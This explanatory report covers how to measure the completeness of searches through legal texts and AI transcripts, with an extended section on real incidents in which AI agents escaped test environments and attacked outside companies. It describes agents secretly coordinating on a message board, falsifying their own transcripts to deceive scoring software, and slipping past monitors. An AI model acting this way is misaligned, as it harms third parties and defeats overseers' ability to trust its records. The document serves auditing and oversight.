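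The two lists may also miss the same obligations, because both start from laws about AI. For example, if an incident exposes personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may require the developer to notify a data protection authority, usually within 72 hours. Neither a collection of AI laws nor a report about them would include that duty. The person who compiles the second list could instead start from events, such as a data leak, an injury or a break-in at another company, and ask a specialist in each field who would have to be told.

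Planted provisions can test steps that a second list can't. The team could take New York's 24-hour duty, assign it to an invented state and replace "disclose" with "notify". Another version could put the deadline in a lead-in and the recipient in a definition several sections away. A third could create the duty only by cross-reference to another law. The team could also plant an old version of a provision beside its replacement to see whether the tool lists the right one. One miss is enough to reveal a weakness, but claiming 95% recall for any of these kinds would require the 59 successes out of 59 calculated earlier.

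The developer doesn't need to estimate recall for the AI laws, because the state laws and the relevant chapters of the AI Act are short enough for a lawyer to read in full. The search tool is more useful for the thousands of pages of data protection, cybersecurity, product safety and financial law, where a duty to report an AI incident may be a single sentence that never mentions AI. A random sample of those pages would probably contain no such sentence, so the developer would have to estimate recall mainly from planted provisions and the list compiled from events.

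## Searching AI records for incidents and harmful outputs

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents three times in about seven weeks. It published enough about each search to show where the searches lost recall and how strong a conclusion the final result can support.

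### Anthropic's three searches

The incidents occurred in capture-the-flag tests, in which a model must break into a machine in a made-up scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open in some tests built by Irregular, an outside company.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search. Staff began on July 23 and had identified three incidents by the next day. They searched 141,006 runs in which they believed a model could have reached the internet. The three incidents involved six runs, so about one run in 23,500 was relevant. In four of the six, a model attacked the same company.

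In September, Anthropic explained that it had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling files for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. They scanned the set and found a fourth incident, from January.

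Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training records and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic first filtered the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged.

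| Search | Transcripts covered | Left out or left unread | Incidents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 | A set that also had internet access | Three |
| August | The omitted set | Not stated | One more |
| Wider scan | About 481 million | About 472 million that the first stage didn't flag | The same four |

### A gap in the collection

The July search missed the fourth incident because it omitted the transcript, which Anthropic found when it later scanned the omitted set. A complete list of runs would have helped. A better prompt for the model reading the transcripts would not have, because the model never received this one.

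When all four incidents are counted, the July search's recall was at most 75% by incident (three of four) and 86% by run (six of seven). If only the 141,006 listed runs were counted, its recall by incident would have been 100% (three of three).

Anthropic found the gap only because someone compiled the transcripts again for another purpose. Comparing the July list with Irregular's records of the tests might have revealed it sooner. Waiting for complaints would not have worked, because the two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions.

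Routine monitoring was also unlikely to catch an incident of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, but doesn't give the sample's size. If the sample was one run in ten, each of the three incidents confined to a single run had a 10% chance of being included. The fourth incident took four runs, so the chance that at least one of them was included was 34% (1 − 0.9⁴).

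Tests run by outsiders raise another question about the collection. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a cybersecurity test and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

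Anthropic knew of that incident when it published the wider scan's result, but didn't count it among the four. The institute's transcripts may not have been in the collection, or Anthropic may have excluded them because it planned a separate assessment. Either way, the statement that the scan found no other serious incidents doesn't cover every test of Claude.

### What the wider scan supports

The wider scan found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity". If those four were a fair test, finding all of them would support a recall of at least 47% at 95% confidence, because a scan with 47% recall would find all four only about 5% of the time (0.47⁴).

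The four known incidents weren't a fair test of the scan's recall. Anthropic designed the scan after finding all four, and it looked for internet access, which they had in common. That also made them easy to detect, because each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and in one the model scanned about 9,000 targets. Finding them again shows that the scan worked as intended, but gives little evidence of its recall for less obvious cases.

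The lack of new finds is more informative. If the collection contained two more incidents as easy to find as the known four, the chance that a scan would find all four and miss both of the others would be at most 2.2%, whatever its recall. (The chance is highest when recall is two-thirds, which gives (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)².) With only one more incident, it would be at most 8.2%. The scan is therefore fairly good evidence that the transcripts it covered don't contain several more incidents of the same kind.

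Recall could be much lower for incidents that look different. A model that broke into another machine on a private network might leave no public IP address or web address in its transcript. The first stage would then discard the transcript before Claude could read it.

Searching for addresses was still better than searching for a model's admission that it had reached a real company. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that in the January run, the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in only 1%. A search for such admissions could easily have missed this run, much as the STAIRS searchers missed documents that never used the word "accident".

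Anthropic's description of the scan mentions no random sample of the 472 million unflagged transcripts. By the formula for ruling out a small number of misses, Anthropic would have to read 26% of these transcripts, or about 122 million, and find no incidents before it could rule out ten or more misses with 95% confidence. At one minute per transcript, that would take people about two million hours.

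An AI model could read that many transcripts. Even at one cent each, this would cost about $1.2 million, which a leading laboratory could afford. But if the model overlooked one relevant transcript in ten, the required sample would grow to about 136 million. If there were a kind of incident that the model never recognized, no sample would be large enough.

A smaller sample would still be useful. If Claude had read another 9.2 million transcripts, drawn at random from the unflagged ones, and found no incidents, Anthropic could have ruled out more than about 150 misses. This assumes that Claude recognizes every incident it reads. Reading the extra transcripts would have roughly doubled the work of the second stage.

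The scan's result also depends on what Anthropic counted as severe. In August, Anthropic reported that models in its internal evaluations had used various misconfigurations without compromising anything outside the test environment. Any number of these less severe cases could exist without contradicting the scan's result.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. By September, after studying the same transcripts in more depth, it had concluded that the models' behavior was misaligned. If the July search had been for misaligned behavior instead of unauthorized access, staff might have found all three transcripts and marked them irrelevant.

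METR could settle some of these questions. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access, for an initial eight weeks, to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It doesn't appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's view of a different document, Anthropic's risk report. The review is based solely on that report, so it doesn't test the search.

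### How often monitors miss incidents

Anthropic also ran the first three incidents through monitors it uses elsewhere, to see which would have caught them. The table shows the share of each model's actions or turns that the monitor flagged or blocked.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model | Incidents caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that stop customers using Claude for cyberattacks | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% | Three of three |
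| Automatic check on actions in the coding tool Claude Code | 66% | 55% | 7% | Two of three |
| Offline monitor that reads transcripts afterward | About 1% | About 50% | Not stated | Two of three |

The offline monitor is the most relevant to a search of old records. Finding two of three incidents is a recall of 67%, but with so few incidents the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 99%. A model's stated reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it.

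Whether a monitor has caught an incident also depends on how many flags a transcript needs before someone reads it. The Mythos 5 run contained 1,881 actions, so a 1% flag rate means about 19 flags. Anthropic counts that as a probable miss. A team that read every transcript with at least one flag would count the incident as caught, but would have far more transcripts to read.

The customer classifiers caught everything partly because the prompts described an offensive hacking exercise, which the classifiers are built to block. They would flag almost any capture-the-flag run, so Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity evaluations. They would probably have flagged most of the 141,006 runs in the July search, with nearly perfect recall.

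Anthropic has since built monitors that block attempts to leave a test environment, and it found that they reliably catch these incidents. This result is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about the incidents when it built the monitors, so the result is similar to a score on a tuning set.

Larger tests of monitors often contain about as many harmful transcripts as harmless ones, which makes their results hard to apply to rare incidents. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of 500 harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of 500 harmless ones. It flags 475 transcripts, 450 of them harmful, so its precision is 95%. In a collection of 481 million transcripts with a handful of incidents, the same monitor would raise about 24 million false alarms.

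The team would have to make the monitor stricter. To flag only 9.2 million transcripts, it would need a false alarm rate of about 1.9%, and to leave people with 10,000 to read, about 0.002%. The rarity of incidents doesn't change the miss rate by itself, but it forces the team to use a stricter cutoff than the one in the test. That cutoff misses more incidents, so the 10% miss rate no longer applies. Test transcripts may also be shorter and more obvious than real ones.

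Simulated incidents could provide a larger test at the right cutoff. Anthropic recreated a capture-the-flag scenario and ran Mythos 5 in it 150 times. The model took at least one severely harmful action in 123 runs (82%). If those transcripts were planted among ordinary ones and the scan found every one, that would be more than the 59 successes needed to support 95% recall. But they all come from one scenario, in which another model simulated the outside world, so the result would apply only to incidents of that kind.

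Human reviewers can also dismiss real problems that a monitor finds. Anthropic's monitors correctly flagged flawed training environments, but reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, and those environments stayed in use.

### When harmful outputs are more common

A regulator searching chatbot logs may have an easier task, because some kinds of harmful output are common enough to sample. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 100,000 contains about 100 harmful ones. If the search tool finds 80 of those 100, its estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%. An AI model would have to do most of the labeling, and people would correct its errors on a smaller sample.

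Anthropic used sampling to measure a less common behavior, in which Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive actions during training on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic drew episodes from groups of similar training tasks, had an AI classifier grade them and weighted the results by the size of each group. The behavior occurred in about 0.025% of training episodes.

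That estimate measures prevalence, not recall. With a simple random sample, estimating a search tool's recall for the same behavior to within five percentage points would take about 1.5 million labels. Anthropic also cautions that its staff couldn't check all the classifiers' outputs by hand, and it has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in the absolute rates.

### Searches by other developers

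In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had behaved similarly during cybersecurity testing. The company was still investigating and promised a full retrospective, Fortune (2026) reports. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026).

Outsiders can't judge recall from a confirmed incident unless the developer also describes what it searched and how. Irregular ran the Google test and, according to the same report, was involved in incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its records could therefore serve as a second list for several developers, but only for tests it took part in.

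OpenAI's case is the best documented because the company let outsiders examine the transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

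OpenAI set the period in scope, which Fortune (2026) gives as July 7 to July 13. Wijk and colleagues put the formal start at June 26, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from July 7 or later. Agents had used similar message boards in training since May, and attacks on OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13. Both were outside the scope, so even a complete set of transcripts for the period would have missed some of what the agents did.

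### Checking transcripts against a second record

The investigators started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the steps in the attack, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain or of the vulnerabilities used. To estimate how much of the activity these transcripts covered, the investigators used a second record, a copy of the message board. They drew messages from it at random, tried to trace each one to the agent that had written it, and used the share they could trace as their estimate.

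Of 100 random messages, 15 concerned the attack, and the investigators found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, which shows that the tracing itself had missed some. OpenAI then drew 2,000 messages, kept the roughly 300 most clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them to their writers. It estimated the true share at roughly 30% after allowing for writers the tracing had missed.

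OpenAI responded with a simpler and broader search for any transcript from the same tests and dates that contained the message board's address, whether or not the agent had attacked anything. This returned 1,196 transcripts, which, together with the first set, gave the investigators about 1,300.

They repeated the check with 100 new messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and linked another six to an agent in the set, leaving one unexplained. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The sample alone supports slightly weaker claims, because the 95% interval for 99 out of 100 starts at about 94.6% and the interval for 93 out of 100 runs from about 86% to 97%.

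During this last visit, the investigators also learned from the extra transcripts that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The smaller set had given them a reasonable picture of the attack but not of this falsification, which matters a great deal to anyone who relies on transcripts as evidence.

Few AI searches have been checked this well for completeness, and the check required very little reading of unselected transcripts. Anthropic could run a similar check by randomly sampling outside connections from network logs and seeing whether each one can be traced to a transcript in its collection.

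However, the method measures coverage by message, so agents that posted many messages dominate the result. If the set had left out 100 agents that each posted one message, the check would almost certainly not reveal them, because they would account for less than 0.2% of the roughly 63,000 messages on the board. Yet coverage by agent would be only about 92%. The check also can't detect agents that read the board without posting, or that communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorized communication sent through the same software system, and the investigators also found agents sharing files on outside services.

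### Missing and altered records

Most of the 1,300 transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, because when an agent's working environment reset, the transcript lost the agent's most recent actions. The investigators estimated that resets had removed about 3–4% of each agent's activity after it discovered the board. An unknown share of transcripts also ended too early.

Some agents made their transcripts show one command while the system ran another, to deceive the software that would score their test. An AI classifier found clear evidence of this in 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The true number is probably higher, since the classifier missed several cases the investigators knew about, including one involving the agent that had started the message board.

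All the falsified commands the investigators found were small and obvious tests. They looked for subtler cases and found none, but acknowledge that sophisticated tampering might be undetectable from the transcript. They also couldn't rule out changes to the message board, because agents had gained administrator rights on a system that ran the underlying software by July 19, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until July 20.

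The search questions also affected the results. An early classifier sweep for deception missed the falsified commands, so the investigators added a separate sweep for tampering. A sweep for other communication channels missed a channel that a sweep for deleted messages found. The estimated share of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts was at least 20% under a narrow definition and around 50% under looser ones that also included some other ways of deceiving the scoring software.

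The investigators had to leave most of the reading to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided. The model overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. It also invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and about 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of the same model. The investigators didn't find it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

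Anthropic uses Claude to review Claude's transcripts, which carries a similar risk. People could guard against a lenient reviewer by reading a random sample themselves, but that wouldn't help if the transcripts were false. Developers also need records that the agents can't change, such as network logs kept on a separate system.

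## Defending a search and stating its result

A developer that has searched its records and estimated the search's recall still has to decide what to tell regulators, affected companies and the public. Lawyers have argued in court since 2012 about how much a searcher must show outsiders, and the rulings differ.

### What judges accepted and rejected

*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* was a sex discrimination lawsuit against an advertising company, with about three million emails to search. The defendants planned to train predictive software in seven rounds, check a random sample of 2,399 discarded documents, and read only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents. They chose 40,000 because reading them at $5 each would cost $200,000. The plaintiffs objected that the plan set no standard for deciding whether the software was reliable.

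In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, Peck (2012) approved the software but rejected the limit of 40,000. He considered the plaintiffs' objection premature, because a court can rarely approve a stopping point until the software is trained and someone has checked the results. It helped the defendants that they offered to show the plaintiffs the training documents and labels in every round, except for privileged documents, according to Carlton Fields' *Court Approved Predictive Coding*. A district judge upheld Peck's orders that April, according to Electronic Discovery Law's *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*. The case established that lawyers could use such software, but it did not settle how good the result had to be, because no one had yet shown a recall figure for the search.

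In 2018, the parties to *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, disputed the recall and precision figures for United Airlines' document search. United had told the plaintiffs that its control set showed an estimated recall of 85% and a precision of 58%. It handed over 3.5 million documents, of which about 600,000 were relevant. The plaintiffs calculated a recall of 97.4% and a precision of 16.7% from United's own validation sample. eDiscovery Daily's *Plaintiffs Granted Discovery Extension Due to Defendant's TAR Review Glitch* reports that United acknowledged a mistake and that the judge gave the plaintiffs six more months for discovery over the defendants' objections.

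United's recall was better than the plaintiffs had expected. But at a precision of 58%, the 600,000 relevant documents would have come with about 430,000 irrelevant ones, and they came with 2.9 million. The plaintiffs could spot the discrepancy because United had given them both sets of figures. A regulator that receives a developer's transcripts could also get far more irrelevant material than expected, so a recall figure should always come with precision.

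*In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation* (2021) concerned an alleged conspiracy to raise the price of chemicals used in polyurethane. The two sides agreed that an estimated recall of 70–80% would be acceptable, but disagreed about which documents to measure it on. Quimbee's *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation* explains that the chemical company BASF wanted to measure recall only on the documents left after keyword filtering. If the keywords had kept 70% of the relevant documents, a reported recall of 80% would have meant an end-to-end recall of 56%.

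The court had appointed James Francis as special master, a neutral expert who advises the judge. He found the defendants' plan unreasonable because it tested recall "only for the search conducted by TAR", as quoted in Sidley's *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation*. He also criticized the defendants for not using their software to analyze what searching past the stopping point would add. He didn't recommend the plaintiffs' plan either, which was complex and required searching to continue until BASF reasonably believed that it had handed over substantially everything. The New York Law Journal (2022) observed that a flaw in one side's method doesn't oblige a court to adopt the other's.

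The defendants then agreed to validate the keyword and TAR stages together. But Francis later recommended that the court order them to resume the TAR process, according to eDiscovery Today's *Special Master Recommends that Defendants Ordered to Resume TAR Process* (2022).

### The generative AI ruling

*Schulte v. LinkedIn* is a lawsuit by LinkedIn Premium subscribers who accuse the company of monopolizing a market. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) dates the order June 30, 2026, while the Westlaw citation that other law firms use gives July 1.

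LinkedIn planned to filter 19 people's files with 25 search strings, then have Relativity's generative AI tool, aiR for Review, make the final decision on each match. Staff would check samples of each kind of decision. The plaintiffs asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler to forbid the keyword filter and make LinkedIn run the tool on every file. They also asked for the elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking the tool's answers.

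Beeler refused all of this because the plaintiffs hadn't argued that the 25 strings were too narrow, and because removing the filter would have meant processing several terabytes of files (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, 2026). Two people's files alone came to about 800 gigabytes. She told the two sides to discuss the strings within 21 days.

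LinkedIn had already disclosed more figures than the parties' interim agreement required. Beeler treated the request as "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side searched. Courts in her district allow this only when a party can point to a specific deficiency in what the other side handed over. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the size of the set, 204,444 documents, and she ruled that this wasn't enough.

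In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026) calls the LinkedIn case the first in which a federal court accepted generative AI for final decisions on relevance. He notes that the plaintiffs never challenged that use and the court never questioned it. LinkedIn won without having to show any recall figure, so the case is weak evidence that the tool works.

The elusion estimate alone would have been of little use to the plaintiffs anyway, because they couldn't have calculated recall without knowing how many relevant documents the tool had found. It would also have excluded any documents that the search strings had removed. The plaintiffs would have done better to request the estimated number of relevant documents in each group, including the group that matched none of the strings.

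### The sample of ChatGPT conversations

Another dispute was over whether outsiders could see the items a search would leave out. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, the New York Times and other news publishers wanted evidence of what ChatGPT did with their articles. They asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million from the tens of billions it held. OpenAI later proposed to run search terms over the sample and hand over only the matches, arguing that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case.

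On November 7, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample, with identifying details removed. On December 2, she declined to reconsider. She reasoned that conversations containing no copied article could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defense, and that removing users' details and restricting access sufficiently protected their privacy. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026.

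If OpenAI's figure was right, the sample contains fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations. That could be enough to estimate a search tool's recall to within two or three percentage points, if someone could identify them among the 20 million. If the publishers had received only the search's matches, they could have measured precision but not recall or prevalence. The orders were based on relevance and don't create a general right to check a search. But they show that a court can give outsiders a very large sample of private conversations under conditions that protect users, which is useful to a regulator when a developer refuses access on privacy grounds.

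### Who should have to show the figures

Lawyers who defend the ruling in *Schulte* argue that a company knows its own data best and should choose how to search it. Audits cost money, and the other side can demand them just to cause trouble. Ahmadia and colleagues add that prompts can reveal a lawyer's analysis of the case, so people may avoid useful tools if they fear a court will make them disclose every prompt. They recommend disclosing the general method, how the team drew and labeled the sample, the results with their intervals, and any corrections. They would let lawyers claim protection for prompts, training decisions and detailed error analysis.

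Requiring a specific deficiency is a problem because outsiders see only what the search returned and can rarely show one without the figures. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* describes *Schulte* as effectively putting the burden on the plaintiffs to identify what was deficient. Outsiders can sometimes do this, for example if a witness mentions an email they never received. Ahmadia and colleagues cite *Deal Genius v. O2COOL* (2023), where one more search term raised doubts about the elusion test, but someone had to run that term over the discard set to find this out.

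Courts haven't always required the party outside the search to show that it missed something. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), the two sides disagreed over whether the defendant had to sample the documents it had rejected at the end of its search, or whether the plaintiffs first had to identify gaps. The court required the defendant to take the sample.

Much of the disagreement comes from failing to separate requests for a new sample from requests for existing figures. Drawing and labeling a new sample costs money, though often not much. At the $5 per document in *Da Silva Moore*, labeling the 3,000 documents that the *Broiler Chicken* order requires would cost $15,000. Disclosing figures that a team has already calculated costs almost nothing. The outsiders have the better argument about those figures, because the searcher can give the counts without revealing its prompts.

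Outsiders need the counts behind a recall estimate as well as the percentage, because the estimate's precision depends on them. A search that found eight of ten relevant documents in a sample and one that found 800 of 1,000 both have an estimated recall of 80%, but the 95% interval is about 44% to 97% for the first and 77% to 82% for the second. In the litigation against Uber over sexual assaults, the parties agreed that Uber would disclose recall and prevalence but argued over the quantities behind them.

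Parties can avoid most of this argument by agreeing before the search on which figures they will exchange. ACEDS's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* notes that the parties in *Cerebras* had agreed to exchange nearly the same figures that the *Schulte* plaintiffs failed to get. WilmerHale likewise advises parties who want such figures to write the requirement into their agreement before discovery begins. A regulator could put the same requirement in a rule, and a company that pays to use a developer's models could put it in the contract.

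### Whether recall and precision settle the matter

In 2026, before *Schulte*, lawyers at the Legalweek conference held a mock hearing about Relativity's generative tool, with Peck as the judge. He ruled that the review was defensible, relying on its validation statistics. Cameron (2026), in *Legalweek’s GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, objects that recall and precision measure retrieval but not interpretation. They don't show whether the AI's summaries were faithful, whether its reasons for withholding a document were correct, or whether it made the wrong witnesses look important.

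Cameron also objects that disclosing the prompt doesn't make the review reproducible, because the same prompt can give materially different results an hour later. He adds that the profession is accepting generative review even though it has had no independent test like the TREC Legal Track, which compared the earlier tools on the same documents.

Ahmadia and colleagues, including Cristin Traylor of Relativity, who spoke at the mock hearing, argue for relying on validation. They say a lawyer can defend a review done with any technology if the review's performance can be measured and explained. A generative tool replaces the older classifier, but the team still tests it on a random sample that people have labeled. They call the variation between runs minor and say that a model set to always choose its most likely answer is more consistent than a team of human reviewers. They agree with Cameron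 that the model's explanations can be wrong, and they recommend sampling for that reason.

Their answer is convincing on whether the search found the relevant items. A sample tests the decisions the tool made in that run, so variation between runs matters only when a team reuses the result for a new run. An independent benchmark would help people choose a tool and would be stronger evidence than studies by a company that sells one, but even a good score wouldn't show the tool's recall on a particular developer's records.

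Cameron's first objection is harder to answer because safety searches often do more than sort items into two groups. STARA found 99.8% of the federal crimes on an earlier list but gave the offense and penalty completely and correctly in only 76% of sampled cases. If a tool finds 90% of a developer's duties and describes 76% of those correctly, the developer has a correct entry for only about 68% of its duties. A team whose tool writes summaries or extracts deadlines should therefore check a sample of entries against the source and report the share that is correct alongside recall.

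The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Cameron accepts AI tools that follow the established TAR process, and would accept other generative tools if someone showed that they were at least as accurate and reliable as TAR had to be. He thinks nobody has yet shown this for most of these tools. A well-designed random sample could provide much of that proof for a single collection.

### What carries over to safety searches

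Several of the courts' practices suit safety searches well. Peck refused to approve a stopping point before seeing results, and Francis insisted on counting what the keywords removed. Both practices apply to any search. In *Schulte*, Beeler applied the same standard to generative AI as to older tools. A developer should do the same, without excusing a tool because it is new or accepting its answers because it is advanced. Proportionality also makes sense when a regulator needs only enough examples to show a pattern.

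The presumption that the searcher knows best is poorly suited to a developer looking for break-ins by its own models. It depends on an opponent who has its own witnesses and documents and can complain to a judge. Here, the people with the strongest interest in a complete search may not know that anything happened. Two of the companies that Claude broke into hadn't noticed. The developer also has a reason to prefer a short list of incidents, since each additional one may bring bad publicity or a lawsuit.

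Under the standard in *Schulte*, nobody outside Anthropic could have challenged the July search that missed an incident, because the collection lacked a set of transcripts that outsiders couldn't have known existed. A developer that claims a safety search was complete should therefore have to give its evidence without waiting for an outsider to find a fault.

The remedies differ too. The plaintiffs in the airline case got six more months, and Francis could recommend more searching. A late search is much less useful if a model is still running with the same access, or if a deadline for reporting an incident has passed. People running safety searches should therefore report critical items as soon as they find them and estimate recall later.

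### A model completeness statement

The statement below is for the developer with 200,000 incident records. It uses the earlier results from the accepted, rejected and unread records. The remaining details are invented.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Collection | We searched 200,000 incident records from January 1, 2025 to September 30, 2026. We compared them with the log of all model runs and explained every difference. |
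| Exclusions | We did not search 1,300 files that contain only images, or records that contractors keep on their own systems. |
| Definition | A record is relevant if it shows a model entering a system without permission. Failed attempts do not count. We fixed this definition on October 5, 2026. |
| Tool | We used [model and version] with prompt 7 and a fixed cutoff, from October 12 to 14. It flagged 5,000 records. Staff read all of them and accepted 4,000. |
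| Sample | After fixing the results, we drew 500 accepted, 500 rejected and 2,000 unread records at random. They contained 475, 100 and 8 relevant records. |
| Result | We estimate that recall is 79.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 88%, and precision is 95%. We probably missed about 980 relevant records: 780 that nobody read and 200 that staff rejected. |
| Minimum | Our plan required the lower end of the interval to reach 75%. It did not. This was our second test. The first, with an earlier prompt, gave an estimate of 71%. |
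| Critical items | These are break-ins to systems outside the company. We found 14 records of them. We also found all 59 test records that we planted, which supports a recall of at least 95% for similar records. The sample of unread records contained no critical ones, but as many as 290 could remain among the 195,000. |
| Label checks | An expert labeled the sample without seeing earlier decisions and recognized 46 of 50 known relevant records mixed into it. If the expert overlooked unread records at the same rate, recall is about 78%. A second expert confirmed the eight unread records. |
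| Known gaps | All the planted records involved stolen passwords. We have not tested whether the tool recognizes a model that persuades an employee to let it in. |
| Expiry | This statement lapses on April 1, 2027. It lapses earlier if we add more than 10,000 records, run a different model or prompt, or discover a critical record that we missed. |

A developer would be most tempted to leave out the row about the minimum. The test leaves a real possibility that the search missed almost a third of the relevant records, which would put recall below the 75% minimum. Without that row, the estimate of 79.5% would look like a pass, and a press release could truthfully call it "about 80%".

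The developer can also use the statement to decide what to do next. If staff reread the 1,000 rejected records and recovered the 200 relevant ones, estimated recall would rise to about 84%. If elusion stayed at 0.4%, the developer could then use a fresh sample of roughly 3,240 unread records to show that it met the minimum, as in the earlier example. Without rereading the rejected records, it would need a sample of about 10,000.

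The statement "nothing was missed" would be false on the same evidence, because the developer probably missed between about 540 and 1,740 relevant records. Even if the sample of unread records had contained nothing relevant, the statement would be unsupported, because hundreds of relevant records could still remain. "We found no other break-ins" is safer because it describes only what the search returned. But most readers will take it to mean that there were no others, and a developer could truthfully write it after a careless search as well as a thorough one.

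If the developer has room for only two sentences, it could write: "We estimate that we found 80% of the break-in records among the 200,000 we searched (95% confidence interval: 69% to 88%). We cannot rule out missed break-ins at other companies." This omits most of the table, but it states which collection was searched and how uncertain the estimate is, and it doesn't imply that the overall figure applies to the critical items.

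Ahmadia and colleagues offer similar wording for lawyers. In their example, recall is estimated at 78%, with an interval of 74% to 82%, from a random sample of 1,200 documents. A sample of that size gives such a narrow interval only if about a third of the collection is relevant. At the 2.4% prevalence of the incident records, the same sample size would give an interval of roughly 60% to 92%.

### Checking by outsiders

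A completeness statement is more credible if someone outside the team has tested it, especially when the developer would prefer to find little. American courts already use neutral third parties for this. Under *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), the parties had to take unresolved disagreements about recall and validation to a special master. METR's agreement to examine Anthropic's transcripts is a similar but voluntary arrangement.

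The outsider should choose the sample. If the team draws it alone, the team can draw several samples and report only the one with the best result, and readers of the statement couldn't tell. To prevent this, the developer first freezes the collection and the tool's answers and gives the outsider a dated copy of the list. The outsider then supplies the random number the software uses to draw the sample. Both sides can rerun the software to confirm that it selects the same records.

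The outsider would do better to relabel all 2,000 sampled records than to check only some of the team's labels. Suppose the outsider rereads 300 of the 1,992 sampled records that the expert marked as irrelevant and finds no mistakes. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the 1,992 labels could still be wrong, which would add about 20 relevant records to the eight in the sample. The estimated number missed among the unread records would then rise from 780 to about 2,730, and recall would fall to about 56%. Relabeling all 2,000 at a minute each would take about 33 hours, which is little work compared with the search itself.

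The outsider can also plant test records that the team doesn't know about, and compare the collection with logs that the team didn't prepare. The comparison matters most, because an outsider who receives only the listed records will repeat any error in the list. If the records are confidential, the outsider could work on the developer's premises and publish only the counts. The developer should be able to remove secrets from the report, but not the recall estimate.

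### The Justice Department's guidance

A US Justice Department memo of December 3, 2026 gave companies another reason to keep records that outsiders can check. In it, Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors what to consider when they evaluate a company's controls on AI, which the department now calls "Super Intelligence". According to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026), prosecutors are to examine whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and did, what warnings they had, and what the AI system did.

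The memo's example questions include whether independent staff can reconstruct an AI agent's actions across systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation starts. Prosecutors should also ask whether it was reasonable to choose zero data retention, which means the AI provider doesn't store prompts and outputs.

A company's choice of which records to keep can limit recall before any search begins. If a tenth of its AI runs leave no record and incidents are spread evenly, a perfect search of the remaining records finds at most 90% of the incidents. A recall estimate based on those records won't account for the missing incidents. A company that chooses zero retention for privacy reasons can still keep its own logs of which agents ran, when, and what systems they contacted, and list the missing contents as a known gap.

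A company might be able to reconstruct, step by step, any agent run that a prosecutor names and still not know which of its million runs deserve attention. Reconstruction requires detailed records of each run. Finding every incident also requires a complete list of runs and a tested way of searching them.

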